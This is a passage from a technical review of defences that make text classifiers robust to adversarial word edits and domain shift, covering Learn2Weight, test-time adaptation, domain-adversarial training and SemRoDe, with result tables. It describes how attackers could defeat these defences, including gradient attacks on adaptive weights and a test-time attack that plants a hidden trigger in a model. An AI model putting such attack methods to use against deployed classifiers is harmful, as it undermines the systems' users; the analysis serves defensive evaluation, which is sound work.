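| **The hardest 10 per cent of SNLI** | 62.6 | 65.75 | 64.25 | −1.65 |

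The last method discards the sentence pairs that are easy for simple classifiers, on the theory that they contain spurious clues. It produced the best accuracy on the new test sets and the worst on the edited pairs. Gokhale and colleagues conclude that filtering significantly harms adversarial robustness.

The filtered classifier was already inaccurate on unedited SNLI pairs, and editing them didn't reduce its accuracy further. A separate attack needed an average of 51.1 queries to fool it, only slightly fewer than the 53.6 needed for the ordinary classifier. Apart from one near-tie, the classifiers that did better on the new test sets also lost less accuracy when the pairs were edited. This doesn't prove that accuracy on new test sets and robustness to editing are related, because an inaccurate classifier has less accuracy to lose and the automatic edits weren't tailored to each classifier.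 Most of the filtered classifier's advantage on the new test sets came from two parts of HANS, where filtering raised accuracy from 28.2 to 46.3 per cent and from 21.7 to 38.5 per cent.

In question answering, robustness to new domains and robustness to edited questions moved in the same direction but by different amounts. Training on five additional datasets raised the share of exactly correct answers from 32.9 to 42.7 per cent in new domains, but only from 59.5 to 61.0 per cent on edited questions. Filtering reduced both, to 21.4 and 47.4 per cent. Gokhale and colleagues also found a positive correlation between the two kinds of robustness when they varied the amount of training data for digit images. More data can improve each for separate reasons, so such a correlation doesn't mean that one causes the other.

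For large language models, the evidence is thin. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) report almost no correlation between the two kinds of robustness for the smaller of two Llama 2 models, a negative correlation for the larger, and a positive one for Mixtral. They compared only three conditions per model: no defence and two defences that use prompts to clean up or rewrite the input. Their two sets of text meant to be unfamiliar to the models contained 300 product reviews and 100 medical cases, and they assumed without checking that the models hadn't seen similar material in training. One of the defences, designed to resist attacks, lowered the larger Llama model's accuracy on attacked prompts from 77.4 to 58.3 per cent.

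The 2026 analysis by Wang and colleagues used no text data. No known study from 2025 or 2026 has trained text classifiers to resist word edits and then measured both their accuracy under a fresh attack and their clean accuracy in a distant domain.

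## Can a classifier adapt its weights to each input?

Datta's defence, Learn2Weight, adapts a classifier's weights to each text the classifier receives. In the main tests, it raised average accuracy on edited reviews from 37 to 79 per cent. It is unclear how much of this gain comes from resisting the edits, because the defended classifier did better on edited reviews than the original classifier did on unedited ones. Datta didn't test the defence against an attacker who knows about it.

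### How Learn2Weight works

The defences in the previous section train one set of weights and use it for every text. Learn2Weight keeps the original classifier, with weights θ, and adds a second network h that predicts how those weights should change for a given text x:

θ* = θ + h(x)

The classifier uses θ* for that text only. To train the second network, Datta follows these steps.

1. Make ten synthetic domains by editing the training reviews with the fast gradient sign method, the same technique the attack uses. The edited reviews keep their original labels.
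2. Train a separate classifier on each synthetic domain, presumably starting from θ. Call the resulting weights θⱼ for domain j.
3. Record the weight difference Δθⱼ = θⱼ − θ.
4. Train the second network to predict Δθⱼ from any text in domain j. The training data also includes the unedited reviews, for which the difference should be close to zero, so the network should learn to leave the weights alone when a text is ordinary.

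The synthetic domains stand in for the attack domain, which the defender can't know in advance. Datta tries up to ten times to generate each one, starting with an edit rate of 0.9 and reducing it by 0.05 after each rejected attempt. Datta accepts an attempt if the edited reviews make the collection more varied and their transfer loss, the extra error the original classifier makes on them, is at most 0.1.

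The transfer-loss limit of 0.1 is hard to reconcile with the attack results. Edits at a rate of only 0.4 lowered the book classifier's accuracy on book reviews by 0.355. The limit would also exclude every real attack domain in the main experiment if the transfer losses are calculated from the accuracies, but admit all of them if Datta's printed losses are used. How closely the synthetic domains resemble a real attack therefore depends on which calculation Datta used.

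### What class-independent features contribute

Class-independent features can't indicate whether a review is positive or negative, but they can indicate what kind of text it is. The second network can use this to choose weights. In terms of probabilities,

P(y | x) = Σ P(d | x) · P(y | x, d), summed over the domains d.

Words like "chapter" and "charger" mainly affect P(d | x), the probability that the text comes from a given domain, while opinion words mainly affect P(y | x, d), the probability of each label within that domain.

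Suppose a sentiment classifier for book reviews gives "predictable" a weight of −0.8 and "charger" a weight of zero. It would classify "the charger gives predictable results" as negative. A second network that associates "charger" with electronics could add 1.2 to the weight of "predictable", raising the score to +0.4 and making the prediction positive. The weight of "charger" would still be zero. If the review said only "the charger came in a box", changing the weight of "predictable" would have no effect, because the final decision still needs a class-dependent feature in the input.

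This example requires training data from electronics reviews, but Learn2Weight's synthetic domains are all edited copies of reviews from one real domain, so the second network is more likely to learn what edited text looks like. In Datta's example of a child who "hoped a modest harassed by the toy", the odd wording is a good sign that someone has altered the text, though it gives little indication of whether the review is positive.

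Datta argues that an attack leaves few class-dependent features in a text, and that the synthetic domains prepare the second network for this. But if the edits had removed nearly all the evidence about the class, no choice of weights could recover the label. The 79 per cent accuracy suggests that the edited reviews still contain much of that evidence.

Datta also argues that Learn2Weight reduces the divergence between the training data and the edited reviews. In the Ben-David bound, however, divergence depends on the two sets of texts and the whole family of classifiers, so changing one classifier's weights doesn't reduce it. Letting the weights depend on the input creates a larger family, which can raise the divergence but not lower it. A larger family can reduce the joint error, because it may contain a classifier that handles both ordinary and edited reviews well. Reducing the joint error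 seems a better description of the method's aim.

### Results

*Learn2Weight* compares its defence with three others. The first, ordinary adversarial training, uses edited reviews from the training domain. The second, defensive distillation, trains one classifier, then trains another to reproduce its class probabilities instead of the original labels. The third applies adversarial training to the ten synthetic domains, which tests whether those texts help even without a second network.

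| Classifier | Attack domain | No defence | Adversarial training | Distillation | Training on synthetic domains | Learn2Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Magazines** | Baby products | 0.381 | 0.639 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.796 |
| | DVDs | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.561 | 0.637 | 0.842 |
| | Books | 0.343 | 0.657 | 0.597 | 0.620 | 0.843 |
| **Baby products** | DVDs | 0.365 | 0.558 | 0.588 | 0.604 | 0.774 |
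| | Books | 0.386 | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.620 | 0.751 |
| | Magazines | 0.401 | 0.661 | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.737 |

Learn2Weight scores between 0.737 and 0.843, while the other defences score between 0.549 and 0.661. Its lead over the best alternative ranges from 0.076 to 0.205. Adversarial training averages 0.609 with ordinary edited reviews and 0.613 with the synthetic domains, so the synthetic texts alone add almost nothing. The rest of Learn2Weight's gain must come from how it uses them.

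The result for ordinary adversarial training counts against Datta's explanation of the attack. Datta attributes the attack to domain-variant features, and so expected this defence to fail because its edited reviews come from the training domain. But it raised average accuracy on edited reviews from other domains from 0.374 to 0.609. Average accuracy on unedited reviews from those domains was 0.669, so training on edits in one domain recovered about four fifths of the accuracy lost to edits in the others. This is further evidence that most of the weakness is common to the domains.

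Datta also tested the defence against attacks made with all five types of substitute. The table averages nine pairs of domains for each type.

| Substitute used by the attacker | No defence | Learn2Weight |
|---|---|---|
| **LSTM** | 0.392 | 0.822 |
| **GRU (a simpler recurrent network)** | 0.422 | 0.797 |
| **Convolutional network** | 0.350 | 0.783 |
| **BERT** | 0.369 | 0.778 |
| **Logistic regression** | 0.462 | 0.749 |

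The defence helped in all 45 combinations, with accuracies from 0.678 to 0.855. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, produced the weakest attack on the undefended classifier but the strongest on the defended one. Learn2Weight did best against LSTM substitutes. The defender's classifier is an LSTM, so the synthetic domains contain edits chosen with an LSTM's gradients, and the second network may have learned to handle that kind of edit in particular. Every test used the same attack algorithm as the training. Testing the defence against a word-substitution attack such as TextFooler would show whether it works on edits it wasn't trained on.

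### Why is accuracy higher on edited text?

Resisting edits should, at best, restore accuracy to its level before the edits. The undefended classifiers scored between 0.624 and 0.739 on unedited reviews from the attack domains. With Learn2Weight, accuracy on edited reviews was higher than this unedited baseline in every pair, by 0.072 to 0.179. Datta's two tables label some attack domains differently, but swapping those domains still gives increases of 0.057 to 0.179.

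Part of the increase may come from the edited test sets, which leave out the reviews that the substitute got wrong, but this can't explain all of it. Even if the undefended baby-product classifier had been wrong about all of the 4 per cent of magazine reviews that a magazine substitute would discard, its accuracy on the rest would have been 0.665 ÷ 0.96 = 0.693, below the defended classifier's 0.737 on the edited versions. The same calculation leaves gaps of at least 0.04 in two other pairs. Each gap is about the size of the sampling error, but the calculation assumes the most favourable case for the undefended classifier.

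Learn2Weight may also adapt the classifier to the new domain, which would be impressive because its second network receives no real text from that domain during training. Ziser and Reichart's method gained only about five points on average, even though it used unlabelled reviews from the new domain.

Another possibility is that the edits reveal the label. The attacker changes a positive review by inserting words that the substitute treats as negative. A classifier trained on many such reviews could learn that strange replacements, like "awfully okay", usually appear in reviews labelled positive. Edited text would then be easier to classify than ordinary text. This would fit the better results against LSTM substitutes, whose edits most resemble those in the training data. But adversarial training on the synthetic domains included the same clues and reached only 0.613, so this explanation requires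 separate weights to make the clues much easier to use.

Running the defended classifier on unedited reviews from the attack domain would help distinguish these explanations. If accuracy rose to about 0.8 there too, the method would be adapting to the domain. If it stayed near 0.67, the improvement would depend on something in the edited texts.

*Learn2Weight* also doesn't report clean accuracy with the defence in place, in either the main text or the appendix, although Datta claims that the method doesn't reduce it. This matters because most texts a classifier receives are ordinary. If one review in 100 is edited, raising accuracy on edited reviews from 37 to 79 per cent adds about 0.4 points to overall accuracy. Losing half a point on the other 99 would cancel that gain. A developer might still accept the loss if the edited texts were fraudulent insurance claims, but would need to know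 its size.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Datta's attacker edits texts to fool an undefended substitute, then submits them to a defended classifier. A more realistic attacker might assume that the classifier has some published defence and prepare for it. This attacker could add a Learn2Weight network to the substitute, then search for edits that fool the combined system. This requires no access to the defended classifier, so it fits Datta's assumption that the attacker knows only the task.

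An attacker could still use gradients without much difficulty. After each edit, the attacker can run the second network, treat the adjusted weights as fixed, and calculate which word to change next. A more thorough attack would also calculate how each word affects the weight adjustment. *Learn2Weight* doesn't report testing either attack.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested nine defences for image classifiers against attackers with full access to the defence. These defences change the image, or the model's internal calculations, each time the model classifies something. None significantly improved on ordinary defences that keep the model fixed, and four made an already robust model slightly less robust.

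One of these defences resembles Learn2Weight, except that it adds corrections to a network's inner activations instead of its weights. Its developers argued that attacking it directly was infeasible because calculating gradients through the correction process was too difficult. Croce and colleagues first repeated the original kind of test, with edits made against the undefended network, and measured 34.5 per cent accuracy. They then treated the final corrections as fixed and calculated gradients through the rest of the network. This approximation reduced accuracy to 9.5 per cent, and a stronger search reduced it to 5.6 per cent, compared with zero for the undefended network.

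The next table gives four of the other results as percentages of edited CIFAR-10 images classified correctly. The last column shows how much longer the defended model took to classify an image.

| What the defence does | Reported | Re-tested | Same model without the defence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Makes predictions agree across altered copies of the image** | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| **Removes noise with a generative model** | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
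| **Makes the image look unedited to a detector** | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| **Increases confidence in the model's first answer** | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |

The last defence failed against an attacker who knew nothing about it and saw only the model's final decisions. It had raised the model's confidence scores, which disrupted attacks that rely on them, but it rarely changed the decisions themselves. The noise-removing defence gave some protection, but only about half as much as its developers had reported.

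Croce and colleagues recommend several checks that would also suit Learn2Weight. They suggest testing a defence with edits made against the undefended model, attacks that use only the model's scores or decisions, and gradient attacks on the complete defended system. An attack designed for the defence should also do more damage than a general one. If it does less, the test is probably badly designed.

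These results don't prove that Learn2Weight would fail. All nine defences were for images and relied on repeated calculations at test time, whereas Learn2Weight makes one prediction with a trained network. However, that should make its gradients easier for an attacker to compute. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) later reported better accuracy than earlier test-time defences under worst-case attacks designed for the defences, again on images.

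### Choosing weights can create a new weakness

Adaptive weights also let an attacker change one word's weight by adding other words. For example, the book classifier adds 1.2 to the weight of "predictable" when a text appears to be about electronics. It correctly classifies "a predictable thriller" as negative, but an attacker could write "a predictable thriller that I read while my phone was on the charger". The opinion is the same, but "charger" shifts the weight of "predictable" from −0.8 to +0.4 and changes the answer.

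"Charger" had no influence on the original classifier, so the adaptation has made a harmless domain-variant word useful to an attacker. A network could reduce this risk by basing its adjustment on the whole text, so that one word had little effect. Datta's tests don't cover edits aimed at the second network, and a good score against edits aimed at the first classifier doesn't imply resistance to edits aimed at the second.

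### The cost of predicting every weight

The appendix to *Learn2Weight* shows that the method's second network must output one number for every weight in the classifier. An LSTM with 64 cells, the size Datta used, has about 93,000 weights if each word vector contains 300 numbers. A network that predicts all of them at once from a summary of 100 numbers needs 9.3 million weights in its last layer alone. Datta used a sequence-to-sequence network, which avoids such a large layer by producing its output step by step, but must generate a very long sequence for each review. Either approach is impractical for the smaller standard version of BERT, which has about 110 million weights.

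Much of this effort may be unnecessary. As the Learn2Weight algorithm is written, its training data contain only eleven different sets of target weights, one for each synthetic domain and one for the original. A simpler system could store these eleven sets and train a small network to choose among or average them. Comparing the two systems would show whether predicting every weight separately has any benefit.

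*Example-based Hypernetworks for Multi-source Adaptation to Unseen Domains* (Volk, Ben-David and colleagues, 2022) uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates weights for another network. It sits on top of T5, a large pretrained language model, and generates only the final classifier's weights, so it has far fewer weights to predict. For example, if T5 summarizes a text in 768 numbers, a linear classifier with two classes needs only 1,538 weights.

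Hyper-PADA trains on several real domains and is tested on one not used in training. For each text, a T5 model generates a short list of words typical of the training domains that the text most resembles. For a sentence pair about mail delivery, taken from a collection of government documents, it generated "travel: city, area, town, reports, modern". The hypernetwork uses these words to generate the classifier's weights. A second T5 model receives the words along with the original text, so they affect both how the system represents the text and how it classifies it.

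In this example, class-independent features help to choose the weights, since "city" and "town" don't indicate whether one sentence follows from another. On average, Hyper-PADA outperformed an ordinary T5 classifier in new domains by 8.4 per cent on sentiment and 14.8 per cent on inference. Volk and colleagues also report a gain of 9.5 per cent on sentiment when both the domain and the language were new. These results are for naturally occurring text and don't show whether the method withstands adversarial edits. An attacker might be able to change the generated words by adding a few references to another topic.

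### Test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model using the unlabelled texts or images it receives in use. Unlike ordinary domain adaptation, it doesn't require the developer to know the new domain before deployment, as *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) explains. That paper examines changes in domain and language as well as corrupted text. *Test-Time Adaptation with Perturbation Consistency Learning* (2023) distinguishes methods that add a training task needing no labels, which the model can repeat on new data, from methods that leave the original training unchanged.

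Many methods adjust the model to reduce the entropy of its predictions:

H = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

Entropy is highest when the classes are equally likely and zero when the model is certain. Reducing it can help when the model is usually right but unsure of unfamiliar text, but it can reinforce an error when the model is under attack. After Datta's edits to the workout DVD review, the classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.258. The quickest way to reduce the entropy is to make "negative", the label the attacker wants, even more likely.

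Methods that keep learning from incoming data can also be attacked through their updates. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that plants a trigger in a clean model this way, without access to the training data or training process. The model then misclassifies inputs that contain the trigger but behaves almost normally on others. Even without an attacker, repeated updates can gradually make a model worse. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that the risk of this drift is greater when the model adapts continuously or no longer has access to its original training data. Learn2Weight avoids both problems after training, because its second network stays fixed and each text gets its own temporary weights.

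Most of the recent work on test-time defence concerns models that combine images and text. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) divides defences into those that update the model during training, those that update it at test time, and those that never change its weights. According to *T-VSS* (2026), several established adaptation methods for these models generally assume clean inputs, which makes them less effective under attack. *TAME* (2026) uses a small network to combine a few learned prompts into one suited to each image, which takes much less computation than predicting all the model's weights.

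A similar design could work for text classifiers, with a few sets of final-layer weights in place of the prompts. No known study has tested such a classifier or Learn2Weight on text edited by an attacker who knows how it chooses its weights.

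## Does training a classifier to ignore the domain protect it?

Training a classifier to ignore which domain a text comes from probably does little to protect it. Such training has barely changed accuracy on new domains, and no known study shows that it makes a text classifier harder to attack. A related method, which treats clean and edited text as two domains and trains the classifier to ignore the difference, does help. In one experiment it raised a BERT-based classifier's accuracy under attack from 13.8 to 39.0 per cent.

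Both methods use alignment, which means changing a network so that texts from two domains produce similar numbers in its inner layers.

### How domain-adversarial training works

The best-known way to align two domains comes from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), which uses a network with three parts.

- The encoder turns a text into a list of numbers, its representation.
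- The label predictor uses the representation to predict the class.
- The domain predictor uses the same representation to predict which domain the text came from.

The developer needs labelled texts from the training domain and unlabelled texts from the new domain. The label predictor learns only from the labelled texts. The domain predictor learns from both sets, because the developer knows where each text came from.

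"Adversarial" here means that two parts of the network are trained toward opposing goals. Training makes the domain predictor better at telling the domains apart while changing the encoder to make that harder. This involves no edited text, unlike the adversarial training described earlier, in which a classifier learns from edited examples.

The loss is

E = L_label − λ · L_domain

L_label is the average error in predicting the labels, L_domain is the error in predicting the domains, and λ sets how much L_domain counts. Training adjusts the encoder and the label predictor to make E smaller. It also adjusts the domain predictor to make E larger by predicting the domains more accurately.

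A small device called a gradient reversal layer, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) also describes, lets standard software do all this at once. The layer sits between the encoder and the domain predictor. It passes the representation forward unchanged, but when the training signal comes back through it, it flips the sign. Each step therefore changes the encoder's weights θ by

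θ ← θ − μ (∂L_label/∂θ − λ · ∂L_domain/∂θ)

where μ is the step size. With a plus sign in place of the second minus, the encoder would learn to make the domains easier to tell apart.

In this invented example, the encoder has one weight per word, which controls how strongly the word affects the representation. The second and third columns show how much each error would fall if that weight increased slightly. The last two columns show the net benefit, which is the fall in label error minus λ times the fall in domain error. Training raises the weight if the net benefit is positive and lowers it if it is negative.

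| Word | Fall in label error | Fall in domain error | Net benefit, λ = 0.1 | Net benefit, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **excellent** | 0.40 | 0.02 | +0.40 | +0.38 |
| **well-written** | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| **chapter** | 0.02 | 0.60 | −0.04 | −0.58 |

With λ at 0.1, the encoder loses only "chapter", which doesn't help it judge sentiment. With λ at 1, it also loses "well-written", which is evidence of a positive review.

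The method has a blind spot. Suppose "predictable" is equally common in reviews of thrillers and of batteries. It doesn't help the domain predictor, so the encoder has no reason to drop it, even though it is a complaint in one domain and close to a compliment in the other. In the notation used earlier, the method evens out P(f | d), how often a feature occurs in each domain. It can't check P(y | f, d), the feature's relation to the label, because the texts from the new domain have no labels. (Invariance penalties, a different approach, use labelled text from several domains to target that relation.)

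### What it gains on text

Ganin and colleagues tested the method on the Amazon reviews, using a network with one hidden layer, 2,000 labelled reviews from one domain and 2,000 unlabelled reviews from another. Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *What's in a Domain?*, trained convolutional networks on several domains at once and tested them on domains that supplied no training text. One task was to identify which of 97 languages a document was in. Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, used BERT and the smaller DistilBERT to classify Amazon reviews and to detect rumours in tweets about five news events, training on four events and testing on the fifth.

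The table compares each classifier with and without domain-adversarial training. The figures are average percentages of correct answers in new domains, except for rumours, where they are F1 scores. F1 combines the share of rumours the classifier found with the share of its rumour warnings that were right. Wright and Augenstein attached the domain predictor at two layers, so each of their models has two results.

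| Classifier | Task | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-layer network** | Amazon reviews | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| **One-layer network, better input features** | Amazon reviews | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| **Convolutional network** | Amazon reviews | 83.6 | 83.5 |
| **Convolutional network** | Language identification | 92.7 | 92.8 |
| **DistilBERT** | Amazon reviews | 89.5 | 89.3, 89.6 |
| **BERT** | Amazon reviews | 91.0 | 90.6, 90.8 |
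| **DistilBERT** | Rumours (F1) | 62.3 | 61.4, 61.7 |
| **BERT** | Rumours (F1) | 63.3 | 62.5, 62.8 |

The largest gain was about one point, and the pretrained models mostly got slightly worse. The method's reputation comes more from its results on images. When Ganin and colleagues trained on computer-generated house numbers and tested on photographs of real ones, the method closed almost 80 per cent of the accuracy gap between training without labelled photographs and training with them.

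Wright and Augenstein suggest that large pretrained models are already fairly robust to a change of domain, so there is little left to gain. Their plots show that the method did change the representations, in some cases mixing the domains more thoroughly. This made no consistent difference to accuracy, which suggests that the domain information wasn't doing much harm.

Another result from Ganin and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. The "better input features" in the table come from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a text from a damaged copy. These features raised the plain network's average accuracy by about four points, far more than domain-adversarial training did, even though they made the domains easier to tell apart than the original word counts did. Ganin and colleagues note that this seems to contradict the theory behind their method, the Ben-David bound,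 which favours representations that hide the domain.

Li, Baldwin and Cohn also trained a network to predict the domain as well as possible. It scored 92.9 per cent on language identification, compared with 92.8 per cent for the network trained to hide the domain. Combining the two approaches gave better results. All the domains shared one half of the network, and domain-adversarial training removed domain information from that half only. The other half could learn domain-specific features. The best version reached 94.9 per cent on language identification, and a variant averaged 84.4 per cent on the Amazon reviews.

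Wright and Augenstein found something similar on rumours. They trained a model for each news event and a shared model, then averaged their predictions, which raised F1 from 62.3 to 64.1. In both studies, modelling domain-specific evidence separately worked better than trying to remove it. The more accurate systems therefore still contain the features an attacker might exploit. The version of Li, Baldwin and Cohn's network that scored 94.9 per cent has a private part for each training domain and uses whichever gives the most confident answer, so an attacker might be able to change which part the network uses.

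### Would it help against an attack?

None of these three studies attacked its classifiers. A direct test would be to train the same classifier on book reviews with and without domain-adversarial training, using unlabelled kitchenware reviews as the second domain, then run a new attack on each version in both domains. No known study has done this for text.

Domain-adversarial training could give some protection. If the encoder drops "chapter", an attacker can no longer exploit an accidental weight on that word. But the method trains only on unedited text. If "excellent" and "splendid" are each equally common in two domains, the method doesn't stop the classifier from giving one a large weight and the other a small one, and an attacker can still swap them. Dropping a word like "well-written" can also reduce the margin by which the classifier gets a review right, as removing "novel" did in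 the earlier example.

In Datta's experiment, the book classifier's accuracy on edited magazine reviews was 0.395, after losing 0.135 to the change of domain and 0.350 to the edits. As a rough estimate, if alignment removed the whole loss from the change of domain and left the loss from the edits unchanged, accuracy would rise to 0.530, barely better than guessing. The gains in the table suggest that the real improvement would be smaller. Alignment between natural domains would be much of a defence only if it also reduced the loss from the edits.

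### Treating attacked text as a domain

Alignment can instead target the edits directly. *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses clean texts and edited texts as the two domains. Song and co-authors (2018) and Bouniot and co-authors (2021) tried the same idea earlier on images.

SemRoDe, short for Semantic Robust Defence, works as follows.

1. Run an existing attack, such as TextFooler, to produce a set of edited texts about a tenth the size of the training data. The attack looks for word substitutions that lower the classifier's confidence, and a separate program checks that each edited text is still close in meaning to the original.
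2. During training, pass batches of clean and edited texts through BERT, which summarises each text in 768 numbers.
3. Measure the distance between the clean summaries and the edited ones as two groups.
4. Add that distance to the usual classification error on the clean texts: L = L_clean + λ · L_distance.

Formento and colleagues obtained their best results with a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

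MMD = ‖ average of φ(h) over clean texts − average of φ(h) over edited texts ‖²

Here h is a text's summary. Formento and colleagues use a function φ that takes account of how each group is spread out as well as its average, so the MMD between two groups with the same average but different shapes is still above zero. If φ left h unchanged, MMD would compare only the two groups' averages.

In the main set-up, the loss does not use the labels of the edited texts, even though the developer knows them. The method can therefore fail even when the clean and edited texts have the same overall distribution of summaries. Suppose each summary is a single number, and the classifier labels a review positive if that number is above zero. Clean positive reviews are at +2 and clean negative ones at −2. An attack then moves the positive reviews to −2 and the negative ones to +2. Every edited review is now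 misclassified, but the clean and edited groups each still have half their reviews at +2 and half at −2. The distance between the two groups is zero, so the extra loss term does nothing to correct the errors.

Real attacks usually stop once the classifier's prediction changes, so edited reviews would end up close to zero and the distance would be above zero. Reducing the distance could still move an edited positive review towards the wrong group. Formento and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the classes might make the defence less effective.

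### What SemRoDe achieved

Formento and colleagues tested their defence on SST-2, AG News and MR, which, like SST-2, consists of film reviews. They used four attacks with different sources of replacement words. TextFooler uses word vectors adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms, PWWS uses the dictionary-like database WordNet, BERT-Attack uses a language model and TextBugger uses GloVe. Each attack could change at most 30 per cent of the words. The table shows the percentage of MR reviews that BERT classified correctly.

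| Training | Clean | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 86.0 | 21.2 | 32.6 | 13.8 | 5.8 |
| **TextFooler edits with correct labels** | 86.8 | 25.8 | 34.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| **Best of five other defences** | 82.6–87.6 | 31.4 | 34.6 | 20.0 | 11.0 |
| **SemRoDe with TextFooler edits** | 85.8 | 37.8 | 44.6 | 39.0 | 28.6 |

SemRoDe is more accurate than every other defence under every attack, and it loses almost no clean accuracy. With RoBERTa, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 12.0 to 54.8 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run and an attack on 500 reviews, so the margin of error is about four points, but most of the gaps between SemRoDe and the other defences are much larger.

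The defence also worked against attacks it hadn't trained on. Formento and colleagues compared the replacements that different word sources suggest for the same word, and found that the average overlap between TextFooler's source and WordNet was only 1.6 per cent. The classifier therefore can't have just memorised the replacement words, and must have learned something more general about edited text.

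On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 11.4 to 40.2 per cent. On AG News it rose from 30.4 to 69.4 per cent, though ordinary training on the edited texts with their correct labels already reached 58.4. But when SemRoDe was trained on PWWS edits of AG News texts, accuracy under PWWS fell from 56.2 to 45.0 per cent. With only one run, it's hard to say whether the drop was due to chance or the method is unstable.

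The type of distance mattered a great deal. Under TextFooler on MR, optimal transport gave 28.6 per cent, a distance that matches only covariance gave 21.0, and L2 distance gave 8.0, which was worse than no defence. So a term that pulls clean and edited texts together isn't enough by itself.

The comparison is also flawed because Formento and colleagues kept the first 11 layers of the model fixed when training with MMD, but let all the layers change when training the ordinary model and most of the rival defences. They did not test a model with the same fixed layers and no distance term, so some of the improvement could come from the fixed layers. Changing the strength of the distance term, λ, does provide evidence that the term itself matters. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8 to 39.6 per cent, though raising it further to 10 brought accuracy back down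 to 31.8 per cent.

### Attackers who change tactics

Datta tested Learn2Weight only with edits made against an undefended classifier. Formento and colleagues attacked the defended classifier itself, which is a harder test. They also tried some attacks that someone who knew about the defence might choose. The table gives accuracy under attack for BERT on MR.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | SemRoDe |
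|---|---|---|---|
| **Inserting characters** | 48.0 | 45.8 | 58.8 |
| **Inserting punctuation** | 36.0 | 34.6 | 51.0 |
| **Choosing word swaps with the model's gradients** | 55.6 | 58.6 | 67.6 |
| **Word swaps, greedy search** | 10.2 | 12.6 | 27.4 |
| **Word swaps, beam search** | 15.6 | 23.6 | 28.2 |

SemRoDe helped against inserted characters and punctuation, although it was trained only on word swaps. Attacks that searched for word swaps in a different way were more effective against it. The TextFooler attack used in training ranks the words by importance once, then replaces them in that order. Plain greedy search has no fixed order, and beam search develops several edited versions at once. These searches reduced SemRoDe's accuracy from 39.0 to about 28 per cent. Under beam search, SemRoDe was only 4.6 points more accurate than adversarial training, a difference that could be due to chance.

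Giving the attacker more synonyms also weakened the defence. With five candidate replacements per word, SemRoDe kept 56.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 44.6 per cent for the ordinary classifier. With 100 candidates, SemRoDe's accuracy fell to 32.6 per cent and the ordinary classifier's to 12.0 per cent. None of these attacks was designed to exploit the distance term, for example by searching for texts that the alignment has moved towards the wrong class.

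The two "domains" in SemRoDe differ only through the attack, so these results provide little evidence about whether domain-variant features make classifiers vulnerable. Words like "chapter" and "well-written", which differ between natural domains, could keep all their influence as long as the attack doesn't change their effect on the representation.

### When alignment forces errors

Alignment can also do harm if the classes are more common in one domain than in the other. If two domains have exactly the same distribution of representations, the label predictor must label the same share of texts positive in both. For example, if 50 per cent of texts are positive in the training domain and 90 per cent in the new one, a classifier that labels 70 per cent positive will get at least 200 of every 1,000 texts wrong in each domain. It will label 700 positive, when 500 are positive in the training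 domain and 900 in the new one.

| Share called positive in both domains | Minimum error, training domain | Minimum error, new domain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **70%** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **90%** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

A share below 50 or above 90 per cent gives an even larger sum. If the alignment is imperfect, the classifier can call more texts positive in the new domain than in the training domain, which lowers the minimum sum by the difference between the two shares. A gap of 10 percentage points would lower it from 0.4 to 0.3.

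Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general limit of this kind:

e_train + e_new ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_representations)²

The left side is the sum of the two error rates. The right side contains the distance between the two domains' class proportions and the distance between their representations, both on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The limit applies when the first distance is at least as large as the second. For the 50 and 90 per cent example with perfect alignment, it guarantees only that the sum is at least about 0.07, so the simple count above gives a much stronger limit. Both show that better alignment can lead to more errors when class proportions differ.

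The Amazon dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews in each domain, so this problem doesn't arise there. The small gains Ganin and colleagues found therefore came from conditions that suit the method. In practice, people like some products more than others, and the developer usually doesn't know the class proportions in the new domain.

The same problem could affect a defence that aligns clean and attacked text. SemRoDe largely avoids it by editing texts from every class. But if a developer collected real attacks on a spam filter, nearly all of them would be spam, since few people try to make ordinary messages look like spam. If half of the clean messages were spam and the developer aligned the clean messages perfectly with the attacks, the filter's error rates on clean and attacked messages would add up to at least about 0.5.

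### Errors even with equal proportions

Equal class proportions don't guarantee success either. Zhao and colleagues give an example with single numbers as inputs. In the training domain the inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. In the new domain they lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. Answering "positive" for anything between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies both domains perfectly.

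Now suppose an encoder adds 1 to inputs from the training domain and subtracts 1 from inputs from the new domain. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they are perfectly aligned. But for a representation above 0.5, the correct label is positive if it came from the training domain and negative if it came from the new one, and below 0.5 the labels are reversed. Any answer the classifier gives is wrong in exactly one domain, so the two error rates always add up to 1. In terms of the Ben-David bound, alignment has reduced the divergence to zero but raised the joint error from 0 to 1.

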